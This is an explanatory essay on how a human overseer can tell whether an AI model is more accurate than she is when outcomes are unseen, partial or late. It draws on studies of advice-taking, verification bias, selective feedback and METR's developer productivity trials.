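An overseer who never sees the right answer can still compare the model's answers with her own. If both are right more often than chance and their mistakes are unrelated, a more accurate model will agree with her more often. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, give the formula for two-option questions. If a is the overseer's accuracy and b is the advisor's, then

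agreement = a·b + (1 − a)·(1 − b)

The first term covers the cases where both are right, and the second those where both are wrong and so give the same answer.

Suppose the engineer judges whether each of many repairs is safe. In half of the cases she feels sure and is right 90 percent of the time. In the other half she guesses and is right 50 percent of the time, which makes her right 70 percent of the time overall. The table shows how often different models would agree with her if each model is equally accurate in both halves and, apart from the one that copies her, makes mistakes unrelated to hers.

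| Model | Its accuracy | Agreement overall | Agreement when she is sure | Agreement when she guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| As accurate as she is | 70% | 58% | 66% | 50% |
| Better than she is | 90% | 66% | 82% | 50% |
| Perfect | 100% | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| Copies her answers | 70% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A perfect model disagrees with her only on the 30 percent of cases she gets wrong, so it agrees with her 70 percent of the time. If she takes agreement as her estimate of accuracy, no independent model can seem better than she is, and a model that repeats her mistakes will seem flawless. Using agreement also makes differences between models look smaller, because a ten-point improvement in accuracy raises agreement by only four points.

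Shared mistakes distort the comparison further. A model that is right 90 percent of the time agrees with her on 80 percent of cases if it errs only where she does, but on 60 percent if it errs only where she is right. She would prefer the first model, although the second would correct all her mistakes.

A faultless learner would not treat agreement as accuracy. She would allow for her own errors by solving the formula for b:

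advisor's accuracy = (agreement − (1 − a)) / (2a − 1)

If she agrees with the model 66 percent of the time and is right 70 percent of the time herself, this gives the correct answer, that the model is right 90 percent of the time. But she has to know her own accuracy, which is also hard to learn without outcomes. If she believes she is right 80 percent of the time, the same rate of agreement implies that the model is right only 77 percent of the time, and if she believes she is right 90 percent of the time, it implies 70 percent for the model. An overconfident overseer will therefore underrate a strong model even if she makes no other mistake.

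The correction also magnifies chance variation. Even if the engineer knew her own accuracy exactly, she would need about sixteen times as many cases to estimate this model's accuracy from agreement as from outcomes.

The engineer's confidence can help her judge the models. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people give agreement more weight when they are sure of their own answer, because that answer is then more likely to be correct. In the table, the perfect model agrees with the engineer on 90 percent of the cases where she is sure, well above her overall accuracy of 70 percent, so she could find out that it is better than she is. The copying model still scores highest on this measure, but she could detect the copying because the model also agrees with all her guesses, while an independent model would match only half of them.

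### People's use of agreement

In their second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung varied advisors' accuracy independently of how often they agreed with the participant. Two boxes of dots appeared for about a sixth of a second, and 46 people judged which held more. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 70 percent of the time. There were four advisors, one for each combination of accuracy (80 or 60 percent) and agreement with the participant (80 or 60 percent), and each appeared a hundred times. Half of the participants heard a tone after each wrong final answer.

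Without the tone, people put more trust in the advisors that often agreed with them and rated the accurate advisors no higher than the inaccurate ones. One of the advisors they favored agreed with 83 percent of people's wrong answers and 79 percent of their right ones, so its agreement was slight evidence that they had made a mistake. With the tone, people's ratings depended mainly on accuracy, although agreement still had some effect.

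People's behavior tracked advisor accuracy a little better than their ratings did. Even without the tone, accurate advisors changed people's confidence somewhat more than inaccurate ones did, though agreement had the larger effect. A simulated learner that weighted agreement by each person's reported confidence could also partly distinguish accurate from inaccurate advisors. Confidence may therefore have guided people's decisions without affecting their questionnaire ratings.

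In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) tested whether people also seek out advisors who agree with them. Across nine experiments, 360 people met two advisors one after the other, then chose which one to hear from on each new trial. Some judged dots without feedback, and others dated historical events with or without feedback. The table shows how often people chose the first advisor named in each row.

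| Choice of advisor | Dots, no outcomes | Dates, no outcomes | Dates, with outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate over less accurate | 57% | 45% | 67% |
| More agreeing over less agreeing | 61% | 63% | 52% |
| Accurate over agreeing | 54% | 49% | 83% |

The figures between 45 and 54 percent are statistically indistinguishable from an even split. When people saw outcomes, they clearly preferred accuracy and did not care about agreement, but when they did not see outcomes, they preferred the advisor who agreed with them more.

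The bottom row is harder to explain. Without outcomes, people on average showed no preference between the agreeing advisor and the accurate one, but they should have preferred the agreeing one if they simply treated agreement as accuracy. Individuals varied widely, and some always chose the same advisor. Jaquiery and Yeung suggest that some people may have grown suspicious because the agreeing advisor in the dots task agreed just as often when they were unsure, which is also the sign that identifies the copying model.

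The same habit affects how people judge machine-learning models. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, had 301 people predict whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their date again. Most people feel sure of their answers on the first twenty cases, but the majority is right on only fourteen. Each person worked with one of three models, all of which were also right on fourteen.

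One model gave the majority's answer every time. Another agreed with the majority on only eight cases but was right on all six that most people confidently got wrong. People saw no outcomes, and the more a model agreed with them, the more accurate, competent and reliable they thought it was.

The effect carried over to ten harder cases, on which all three models gave identical answers. When people disagreed with the model on these cases, those who had used the copying model switched to the model's answer more often than those who had used the model that corrected the majority's mistakes, by about half a standard deviation. Those who had used the copying model also followed the model more often when it was wrong.

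The influence of earlier agreement with the model faded once people had a single figure for its accuracy. In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first twenty cases that the model had been right on either 50 or 80 percent of them. Participants' reliance on the model in later cases then depended mostly on that figure, and earlier agreement no longer had a clear effect. People seem to use agreement to judge accuracy only when they lack direct evidence of it.

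### Many trials without outcomes

Repetition alone does not seem to teach people much. In the experiment by Kovach and colleagues, people judged age from 160 photographs with an AI's help and never learned anyone's true age. Their first judgments were right 62 percent of the time. The AI was right 76 percent of the time, making it more accurate than 98 percent of the participants, yet their final judgments were right only 66 percent of the time. Neither their accuracy nor their use of the advice changed noticeably over the session.

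Afterwards, people who had received no information about the AI estimated that it was right 67 percent of the time. The AI had agreed with participants in about 63 percent of cases, and the estimate fell between that figure and its true accuracy, which is consistent with people relying partly on agreement. But people who had read at the start that the AI was right about 76 percent of the time gave nearly the same estimate, 68 percent, so both groups may have just used the scale cautiously.

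Kovach and colleagues also checked whether people turned against the AI after it seemed to make an obvious mistake. They picked out 3,122 rounds in which a participant was at least 90 percent sure, the AI contradicted the participant, and the participant moved their answer by no more than five points. On the next photograph, people changed their answer after the AI's recommendation 11 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent after other rounds.

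Most of that gap comes from differences between people. Someone who rarely follows the AI is more likely to ignore it both when it contradicts them and on the next photograph. When the researchers compared people with their own usual behavior, and allowed for the round and for how sure they were of the new answer, the gap shrank from eleven percentage points to 0.7, which could easily be chance. The average movement toward the AI's recommendation also fell by 0.7 points, a statistically clearer but still tiny drop. The evidence that people hold an unconfirmed mistake against a model is therefore weak at most, which fits what happened in the conversations with a model that was never right.

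### When people detect a poor advisor unaided

People can sometimes recognize a poor advisor without seeing any outcomes. In the first experiment by Pescetelli and Yeung, 46 people judged dots with help from advisors who were right 80 or 60 percent of the time and whose mistakes were unrelated to the participants' own. The accurate advisors influenced people more, whether or not a tone revealed wrong answers. Without the tone, people also tended to rate the accurate advisors as more trustworthy, but that group had only 23 people, so the difference could have been chance.

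People even learned whether an advisor's confidence predicted its accuracy. Every advisor sounded sure half the time, but two were always right when they sounded sure, while the other two were no more accurate when they sounded sure than when they didn't. The first two had more influence, again with or without the tone.

These were good conditions for learning from agreement. People were right about 70 percent of the time, they met each advisor a hundred times, and no advisor shared their mistakes. Conditions were worse in Jaquiery and Yeung's dots task, where the better advisor agreed with people 63 percent of the time and the worse one 54 percent. Over sixty trials with each, about four people in five would have seen the better advisor agree more often, and people slightly preferred it.

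In the dates task, people were right only 59 percent of the time, so the two advisors' agreement rates differed by just four points. People also had only fifteen trials with each advisor. About half of them would have seen the better advisor agree with them more often, and about a third would have seen the opposite. No method of learning from agreement could have worked reliably, so the lack of a preference doesn't show that people reasoned poorly.

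People can also sometimes judge advice by its content. Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants learned to tell good advisors from bad ones without feedback when the advice was a year for a historical event, with a range around it. Jones and colleagues describe three clues that could have helped the participants. A very wide range suggests that the advisor is unsure, a date of 1450 for the US constitution is obviously wrong, and a date close to the truth may jog the person's own memory. A choice between two options provides less of this information, and a fluent argument can make an implausible answer sound reasonable.

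Jones and colleagues designed their experiments so that agreement with the model gave students no clue to its accuracy. Each student had answered two of the first four questions correctly, so the model agreed with two of the four answers whether it was always right or never right. Confidence was little help either, because the researchers had picked answers that students felt sure about, and 45 percent of the answers people gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong. The experiments therefore show what happens when people have neither outcomes nor a usable substitute. An overseer who knows her field well and works with a model for months would have more evidence of its accuracy.

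The engineer would learn less from the model's agreement with her as the work got harder. If she were right on only 55 percent of cases, a perfect model would agree with her 55 percent of the time and a coin flip would agree 50 percent of the time. She would need hundreds of cases to tell them apart. If she saw the outcomes of even some of her decisions, a coin flip would usually be wrong within the first two or three, and a single error would rule out a perfect model.

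## Can a faultless learner find out that the model is better if only some outcomes are seen?

Seeing only some outcomes does little harm if they are a fair sample, because the overseer just needs longer to collect enough of them. Learning is harder when the overseer's own decisions determine which outcomes she sees. For example, the engineer hears only about the repairs she accepted, and a doctor might learn whether a patient was ill only if she orders a biopsy.

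A learner who makes no mistakes can often find out that the model is better even if she sees only some outcomes. To do so, she also has to draw conclusions from the cases whose outcomes she doesn't see. The main pessimistic result is about a learner who ignores those cases.

### A doctor who learns only from biopsies

That result comes from *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023), which models an expert supervising a machine over a long series of high-stakes decisions. For each patient, a doctor forms her own judgment, sees the machine's recommendation, combines the two by Bayes' rule and orders a biopsy if illness seems likely enough. She doesn't know whether the machine is better or worse than she is, but she knows how common the illness is, how often she errs and how often each kind of machine errs. Whenever they disagreed, she would follow the machine if she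 were sure it was better and overrule it if she were sure it was worse.

The doctor learns the truth only when she orders a biopsy, so she updates the odds that the machine is better only in those cases. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* calls this habit *verification bias*.

Suppose 200 of every 1,000 patients are ill, and she orders a biopsy whenever she puts the chance of illness at 20 percent or more. She judges 80 percent of ill patients correctly, and the same share of healthy ones. The better machine would get 90 percent of each group right, and the worse one 70 percent. Either machine's errors would be unrelated to hers. With these numbers, she follows the machine if she thinks it is more likely than not to be the better kind, and otherwise uses her own judgment.

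Now suppose that the machine really is the better kind. Among ten typical patients on whom they disagree, it is right about seven.

| Patient | Doctor's judgment | Machine's advice | Truth | Who is right | Does she learn the truth if she follows herself? | Does she learn it if she follows the machine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Ill | Healthy | Healthy | Machine | Yes | No |
| 7 | Ill | Healthy | Ill | Doctor | Yes | No |
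| 8 | Healthy | Ill | Ill | Machine | No | Yes |
| 9–10 | Healthy | Ill | Healthy | Doctor | No | Yes |

If she follows her own judgment, she biopsies patients 1 to 7 and sees that the machine was right about six of them. The only correct answer she doesn't learn about is the one for patient 8, whose illness she overlooked. If she follows the machine, she biopsies only patients 8 to 10 and sees that it was right about one and wrong about two. She never finds out that it correctly cleared patients 1 to 6, whom she would have biopsied unnecessarily.

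Even if she also counts the patients on whom she and the machine agree, the outcomes she sees still count against the machine. When she follows the better machine, 260 of every 1,000 patients have biopsies, of whom 180 are ill and 80 are healthy. Each true alarm multiplies the odds that the machine is better by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, and each false alarm multiplies them by 0.1/0.3, or one third. She therefore needs more than four true alarms to offset each false alarm, but she sees only 2.25. Her confidence in the machine falls until she goes back to her own judgment.

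She then biopsies the patients she thinks are ill, including many whom the machine called healthy, so she sees its correct all-clears as well as its alarms. Her confidence in the machine rises and she starts following it again, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. In the long run, she follows the machine for about 47 percent of patients and diagnoses about 85 percent of patients correctly. If she always followed it, she would diagnose about 90 percent correctly.

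de Véricourt and Gurkan proved exactly when this happens. Let p be the share of patients who are ill. The better machine raises an alarm for a share *a* of ill patients and a share *f* of healthy ones, and the worse machine for shares *a′* and *f′*. The doctor never settles on the better machine if

p × a × log(a / a′) ≤ (1 − p) × f × log(f′ / f)

The left side is the average evidence for the machine from true alarms, and the right side is the evidence against it from false ones. In the example, the two sides are equal when 33 percent of patients are ill. Below that percentage, the doctor hesitates forever, and above it she learns that the machine is better.

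A doctor can also make the opposite mistake, taking the worse kind of machine for the better one, when the illness is common. If she follows the machine, most of the alarms she sees are true, so its record looks excellent. In the example, if more than 65 percent of patients are ill, she ends up certain which kind of machine she has, but whether she is right depends on chance.

### Learning from the patients she did not biopsy

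The doctor in this model is not a faultless learner, because she ignores evidence. The better machine raises 260 alarms per 1,000 patients and the worse one raises 380. She could eventually tell them apart by counting alarms, without any biopsy results. De Véricourt and Gurkan proved that a doctor who updates by Bayes' rule on every patient, with or without a biopsy, always learns which kind of machine she has.

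The doctor can still recognize the better machine if she gives cases without a biopsy only part of the weight they deserve. In the example, about a third of the proper weight is enough.

Using this evidence requires a lot of background knowledge. A machine that raises an alarm for 38 percent of patients could be the less accurate kind if 20 percent of the clinic's patients are ill, or the more accurate kind if 35 percent are. A doctor who doesn't know how common the illness is could estimate it from her own judgments, but only if she knows how often she is wrong. An overseer of a new AI model may know none of these figures. She also has to consider a range of possible accuracies, not just two as the doctor did.

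ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both researchers work, presented the result as a reason why people might override a good machine without mistrusting it. Mistrust can still make the problem worse. If the doctor counts each of the machine's errors more than about 2.1 times as heavily as she should, the cycle in the example stops and she rejects the better machine for good. In the picture-recognition experiment discussed earlier, people seemed to overweight errors by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3, which would not be enough to stop the cycle.

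### Late outcomes and random checks

The model assumes that the doctor never learns whether a patient without a biopsy was ill. In practice, some ill patients get worse and come back, which could make her view of the machine even less accurate. Of every 1,000 patients, the better machine wrongly clears 20 who are ill and correctly clears 720 who are healthy. The 20 may return, but the 720 have no reason to, so she would see more of its errors and no more of its successes. Late outcomes help only if she also counts the patients who stayed well.

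The model also assumes that she thinks only about the patient in front of her and never orders a test just to learn about the machine. Random checks remove this assumption, but how well they work depends on how she uses the results. Suppose she follows the machine, tests a random sample of the patients it clears, and simply adds these results to her biopsies. She then has to test more than 27 percent of the cleared patients before the combined record stops counting against the better machine, because with fewer checks the biopsies outnumber them too heavily.

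If she instead tests patients chosen at random from everyone, regardless of the machine's advice, and judges the machine on those patients alone, her sample is fair. She will then get the right answer once she has seen enough outcomes, whatever share of patients she tests.

### When rejecting the model ends the evidence

The doctor keeps learning about the machine even when she overrules it, because she can compare its advice with the results of biopsies she orders anyway. The engineer learns nothing from the repairs she discards, because nobody runs them. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) analyzes this kind of choice, where a person either avoids a situation and learns nothing about it, or tries it and finds out whether it was good or bad.

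Suppose the engineer expects her own repairs to work 65 percent of the time and accepts the model's repairs as long as she expects them to do at least as well. She starts with an estimate of 70 percent for the model and a prior strength of 10. If the model's first repair fails, her estimate falls to 64 percent. She then stops accepting its repairs, so she sees no more outcomes and her estimate stays at 64 percent.

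If a model is right 95 percent of the time, the engineer still has about a 6 percent chance of giving up on it permanently, mostly because the first repair might fail. This can happen even though she applies the updating formula perfectly. If she were too optimistic about a bad model, she would keep accepting its repairs and discover her mistake, but once she gives up on a good model, she sees no more outcomes that could correct her. An engineer who planned further ahead would accept a few more repairs to learn from them, which would make this mistake rarer but not impossible.

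Missing outcomes mislead a learner more if the learner also reasons badly. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) studies people who see early draws and then decide whether to continue, and who wrongly believe that a good draw makes a bad one more likely. It attributes their false conclusions to this belief and the draws they never see, acting together.

### What people do about outcomes they never saw

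Einhorn and Hogarth explained in "Confidence in Judgment" (1978) how experience can sustain false confidence. Someone who selects job applicants sees how the people she hired turn out, but not how the people she rejected would have done. Suppose that 70 of 100 applicants would do well, and she picks 20 by a method no better than chance. About 14 of the 20 will succeed, and she may credit her judgment. She won't learn that about 56 of the 80 she rejected would also have done well. Training can raise her hires' success rate further, since only they receive it.

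An overseer can misjudge her own screening in the same way. If the model is right 95 percent of the time, about 95 percent of a random selection of its repairs will work. So if the engineer accepts the repairs that look right to her and nearly all of them work, she may conclude that she is good at spotting bad ones even if she is choosing no better than chance. Overrating her judgment would then make her quicker to overrule the model.

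Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010), in "Why So Cynical?", tested selective feedback by having participants watch short videos of strangers and decide whether to trust each one with money. Participants who learned how every stranger had behaved became less cynical. Those who learned this only about the strangers they trusted kept underestimating how trustworthy strangers were. The engineer's feedback is selective in the same way, although the participants were judging many different people rather than one advisor's record.

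Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007) proposed in "Constructivist Coding" that people who get no feedback on a case remember the outcome they expected as if it had happened. Participants' judgments in their study fit this idea.

The habit would have mixed effects on the doctor. If she follows the machine, she assumes that patients 1 to 7 are healthy and credits it with seven correct answers she never checked. Patient 8 brings its count to eight of the ten disagreements. If she follows herself, she assumes that patients 8 to 10 are healthy and counts the machine right on six. Both counts are closer to the true figure of seven than the one in three she would see by following the machine and ignoring the gaps. However, the invented outcomes always favor whomever she followed, so if she followed a bad machine, they would count in its favor too.

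Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment with AI advice, in which people's choices determine which outcomes they see. Biswas and colleagues showed everyone all the correct answers, and Jones and colleagues showed people either all of them or none. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) gave people no feedback on any of eight decisions, on the grounds that professionals often get none or get it very late. The case that selective feedback hinders learning about AI therefore rests on theory and on experiments about other things.

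### Developers who never saw the comparison

Software developers who want to know whether AI speeds them up can see how long a task took with AI, but not how long the same task would have taken without it.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They first estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

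Before starting, the developers predicted AI would cut their time by 24 percent. Afterwards, they thought it had cut their time by 20 percent. In fact, tasks took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, with a margin of error from 2 to 39 percent. Outside experts had predicted savings of 38 to 39 percent.

The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest. Their predictions for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. But they were wrong about the difference AI made to how long the tasks took.

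The developers could hardly have corrected their error from their own records. Each finished about fifteen tasks, roughly half of them with AI. If the times for such tasks typically vary by a factor of two in either direction, one developer's comparison would commonly be off by about 40 percent, enough to hide a slowdown of 19 percent. Their final estimate of 20 percent was close to their original forecast of 24, as one would expect if they had learned little. The variation in task times explains why the error lasted, but not why they were so optimistic at the start. The trial also measured how useful the AI was, not how often its answers were right. Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, checking output and sitting idle.

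The slowdown is no longer a good guide to current tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial that began in August 2025 with newer tools. For ten developers from the first trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18 percent, with a margin of error from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. For 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4 percent, and the range again included a small increase.

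METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because developers were avoiding work without AI. Some refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without it. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks that barred it. The people and tasks that AI helped most were therefore the most likely to be missing. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, probably contributed to this.

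People's own estimates have meanwhile grown much larger. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much more valuable the work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

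METR has since tried giving everyone the same task so that researchers can compare people directly. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. Researchers randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot measures the gain from using a better model, not the gain from using AI at all.

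## How many outcomes does it take to tell that a model is better?

An overseer who sees a fair sample of outcomes will eventually find out whether the model is better than she is, but she may need hundreds of cases. Most cases don't help her compare the two, because both she and the model get them right.

### Cases that help and cases that don't

Suppose the engineer is right about 85 percent of repairs, the model is right about 95 percent, and their errors are unrelated. If both attempt the same 2,000 repairs and somebody tests every version, the average result is:

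| | Engineer right | Engineer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 1,615 | 285 |
| Model wrong | 85 | 15 |

Both were right or both were wrong on 1,630 of the repairs, so only the other 370, or 18.5 percent of the total, help to rank them. The model was right on 285 of those 370, or 77 percent.

Two equally good judges would each win about half of the informative cases, so the engineer has to rule out that the model was merely lucky. Statisticians usually want a test that wrongly finds a difference at most 5 percent of the time when there is none, and that detects the real difference 80 percent of the time. If w is the share of informative cases that the better judge wins, the number of informative cases needed is roughly

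(0.98 + 0.84 × √(w × (1 − w)))² / (w − 0.5)²

With w at 0.77, this comes to about 24 informative cases, or roughly 130 repairs. If the engineer learns only one outcome in ten, she needs about 1,300 repairs. If she followed her own judgment on all of them, she would make about 130 more mistakes than the model. The 1,300 figure assumes that the outcomes she sees are a fair sample, which they are not if her own choices keep her from seeing some of them.

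The table gives the numbers for other cases, including a comparison between two models that are right 95 and 98 percent of the time.

| Accuracies compared | Errors of the better one that the other shares | Informative share of cases | Informative cases needed | Cases needed in all | Cases needed if one outcome in ten is visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% and 95% | None | 20% | 29 | 145 | 1,450 |
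| 85% and 95% | As many as chance predicts | 18.5% | 24 | 130 | 1,300 |
| 85% and 95% | Half | 15% | 15 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 95% and 98% | As many as chance predicts | 6.8% | 38 | 560 | 5,600 |
| 95% and 98% | Half | 5% | 19 | 385 | 3,850 |

The two models are harder to rank against each other than the old model was against the overseer, because they are closer in accuracy and both are usually right. She may therefore need four times as many outcomes to tell whether an upgrade is worth paying for as to tell whether the old model was better than she was.

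Shared errors make ranking easier. The model leads the engineer by ten points in each of the first three rows, but she wins fewer cases when she shares more of its errors. If the model errs only where she does, it wins every informative case. Six wins out of six are then enough to tell that the model is better, and about 80 repairs will usually include six informative cases.

These figures apply only when the engineer has both answers to every case. She normally has only one, because she either accepts the model's repair or writes her own. To compare her success rate with the model's, she would need about 140 outcomes for each, or 280 in all. She would also have to assign the repairs at random, because if she kept the hard ones for herself, her record would look worse than it should.

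She needs far fewer outcomes if the question has only two possible answers, such as whether a repair is safe. Whenever she and the model disagree, exactly one of them is right, so she knows which cases are informative before anyone checks them. Checking about 24 disagreements would be enough to show whether she or the model is better, but it wouldn't show how often either is right.

The 5 percent standard is also stricter than many decisions require. Suppose the engineer chooses whoever is right in more of the first five informative cases, which take about 27 repairs to collect. She will pick the model 92 percent of the time. With two models that are right 95 and 98 percent of the time, the same rule picks the better one 86 percent of the time, after about 74 cases. To do this well, she has to keep the whole record in mind. If someone learns at a fixed rate, her estimate never settles, however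 many outcomes she sees.

### A record without errors

A perfect record is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that fails 3 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of completing 100 repairs without an error. So after 100 clean repairs, the engineer can rule out error rates above about 3 percent with the usual 95 percent confidence, but not lower ones. In general, n trials without an error rule out error rates above about 3/n. A single failure in 100 raises the limit to about 4.7 percent.

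This is good enough for some purposes. If the engineer knew that she failed 15 percent of the time, nineteen clean repairs in a row would be fair evidence that the model fails less often than she does. But a model that is right 95 percent of the time has only a 38 percent chance of getting its first nineteen repairs right, so she shouldn't require such a run before trusting the model.

For rare, serious errors, the number of outcomes needed becomes impractical. To be fairly sure that fewer than one repair in a thousand takes down the billing system, the engineer would need about 3,000 repairs without such a failure. At 100 repairs a week, that would take about thirty weeks, and after even one failure she would need many more repairs.

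### Knowing one's own accuracy

To tell whether a model is better than she is, an overseer also has to know her own accuracy. If the engineer knew for certain that she was right 85 percent of the time, she would need only the model's outcomes, and about 80 would be enough. But if she mistakenly believed she was right 95 percent of the time, no number of the model's outcomes would convince her that a model with 95 percent accuracy was better, and she could overrule it too often even after learning its accuracy perfectly.

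She also needs outcomes to learn her own accuracy. If she checked 100 of her own answers and found 85 right, her true accuracy could easily be seven percentage points higher or lower.

In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju examined how people's views of their own performance affect their use of AI advice. They gave 249 people two batches of six difficult multiple-choice questions in logical reasoning. People answered each question, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The AI was right on four questions in each batch. After each batch, people guessed how many they had answered correctly. Those who guessed too high relied on the AI less than those who guessed accurately.

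Overconfidence may not have caused all of this difference, because people were guessing the score they had reached with the AI's help. Rejecting correct advice lowered that score, which made people more likely to count as overestimating it. Chance also matters when there are only six questions. Someone who gets 60 percent right in the long run will score two or lower in about 18 percent of six-question batches, and will seem overconfident if she guesses four.

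Between the batches, some participants received a tutorial that gave them four more questions, showed them the correct answers and explained any mistakes. The tutorial clearly improved people's estimates of their own scores. Those who had overestimated themselves seemed to use the advice more appropriately afterwards, but the improvement was not statistically clear. Those who had underestimated themselves used the advice less appropriately and got fewer questions right. The researchers suspect that these people began to feel superior to the AI after learning that they were better than they had thought.

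That would be a reasonable mistake for someone who had just received better news about herself than about the AI. The AI got only two of the four tutorial questions right, a lower rate than in the main batches. To make good use of a more accurate opinion of herself, an overseer needs an equally accurate opinion of the AI.

### Outcomes that arrive late

Delay alone doesn't make an outcome less informative. If the engineer learns in June that a repair from March failed, and she can still tell which repair it was and who wrote it, a faultless learner would update exactly as if the news had come in March. But the model may have changed by June.

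Suppose the model proposes 100 repairs a week, the engineer learns the outcome of one in ten, and each outcome takes eight weeks to arrive. The model takes 13 weeks to propose the 1,300 repairs she needs, and the last outcomes arrive after 21 weeks. If her company replaces its model every four months, this model will have been replaced about a month before she can tell that it was better than she was.

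For the first eight weeks after a model is replaced, all the outcomes that arrive are from the old model. If the old model was right 80 percent of the time and the new one is right 95 percent of the time, an engineer who attributes these outcomes to the new model will conclude that the new model is less accurate than she is.

The old record is still some evidence about the new model, since successive models from one developer probably have much in common. The engineer's estimate depends heavily on how much weight she gives that record. Suppose she saw 80 successes in 100 outcomes from the old model and then 38 in 40 from the new one. If she counts all the outcomes equally, her estimate is 118/140, or 84 percent, just below her own accuracy. If she counts the old record as only ten outcomes, eight of them successes, her estimate is 46/50, or 92 percent.

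Users of coding agents may rebuild some of their trust after each release. *AI Agent Autonomy*, Jellyfish Research's analysis of vendor data, found that the longest uninterrupted runs with Claude Opus 4.7 started out fairly short in mid-March, rose above 150 minutes, and settled near 90 by late April. The longest runs with the older Opus 4.6 stayed between 70 and 100 minutes. Jellyfish Research suggests that people explore what a new model can do and gradually learn how long to let it run. But this is weak evidence about trust, because run length also depends on the model's speed and the work people give it.

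People also seem to give late information less weight than they should. In *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback* (Cotet, Poensgen and Krajbich, 2026), people repeatedly chose between two of six colors or patterns, each worth a different number of points, with no AI or advice involved. They saw part of the points right after choosing and the rest one trial later. Both parts counted equally toward their pay, which they received at the end, so they had no reason to prefer early points.

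People nevertheless weighted the immediate part 2.4 times as heavily as the delayed part in one study and 1.4 times as heavily in another. In the first study, they chose the better option 88 percent of the time when it gave more of its points early, but only 53 percent of the time when it gave more of them late and the worse option gave more early. The bias grew as the experiment went on. It also appeared when people watched somebody else make the early choices.

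The delay was only one trial, and the screen showed which option each number belonged to. Overseers usually wait longer and get less help matching outcomes to choices. An engineer might see within minutes that a model's repair passes its tests, then learn a month later that it has overcharged customers. If she gives the quick result twice the weight of the slow one, she will overrate a model whose repairs tend to pass tests and fail later.

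Delay may do less harm when people have something simple to learn. In *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning* (Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025), which again involved no AI or advice, students sorted rectangles of dots into two categories over 600 trials. Some students heard after every answer whether it was right. Others heard only after every six answers, with a tone for each correct answer and then a lower tone for each wrong one, so they could work out how many they had got right but not which ones.

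When the category depended only on a rectangle's size, the two groups ended up almost equally accurate, at 85 and 84 percent, although students with deferred feedback learned more slowly at first. When the category depended on a combination of size and dot density, accuracy was 82 percent with immediate feedback and 71 percent with deferred feedback. The true gap was probably wider, because these averages exclude students who never learned the task, including eight of the 24 with deferred feedback on the harder task. Further experiments with other shapes and rules had more complicated results, so the size of the effect depends on the material.

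Similarly, an overseer who hears only that 95 of the month's 100 repairs worked can use the updating formula to estimate the model's overall accuracy. But she can't learn which kinds of repair it gets wrong, because she can't match the failures to the cases.

With several advisors, people may also blame the wrong one. Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this with AI advisors in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*. In a naval battle game, 26 people divided five aircraft between attack and defense over seven one-minute steps. One AI recommended how many to send to attack, and another how many to keep for defense. Each person played six games and received a final score after each.

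The timing of the defense affected scores most, and the defensive AI gave poor advice on it. Sending aircraft late and a few at a time worked best, but the AI tended to recommend sending them early and together. After bad games, people often delayed their attack instead, which mattered much less. As a result, they changed how they used the attack advisor rather than the defensive one.

Parakh and Feigh attribute this to the late feedback, but they had no comparison group that received feedback after every step. The game also displayed a running score, so players had some idea of how they were doing before the end. Players might have made the same mistake with immediate feedback, because holding aircraft back after a defeat is natural.

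### An aid that gets better while people use it

An AI tool may improve after people have formed an opinion of it. *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of color-judging task as Holland, Perry and Neyedli. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 percent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 percent for another. Trust fell in both groups. In a second experiment, the aid's reliability rose from 70 to 100 percent, and trust rose.

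We might expect trust to fall at first in the group whose aid began at only 50 percent accuracy. But it should not have kept falling if people had seen the outcomes and learned from them. Suppose the aid improved by ten points every fifty trials. Even if a learner wrongly assumed that the aid never changes, an initial estimate of 70 percent with a prior strength of 10 would drop to 53 percent after the first fifty trials and then climb to 75 percent by the end.

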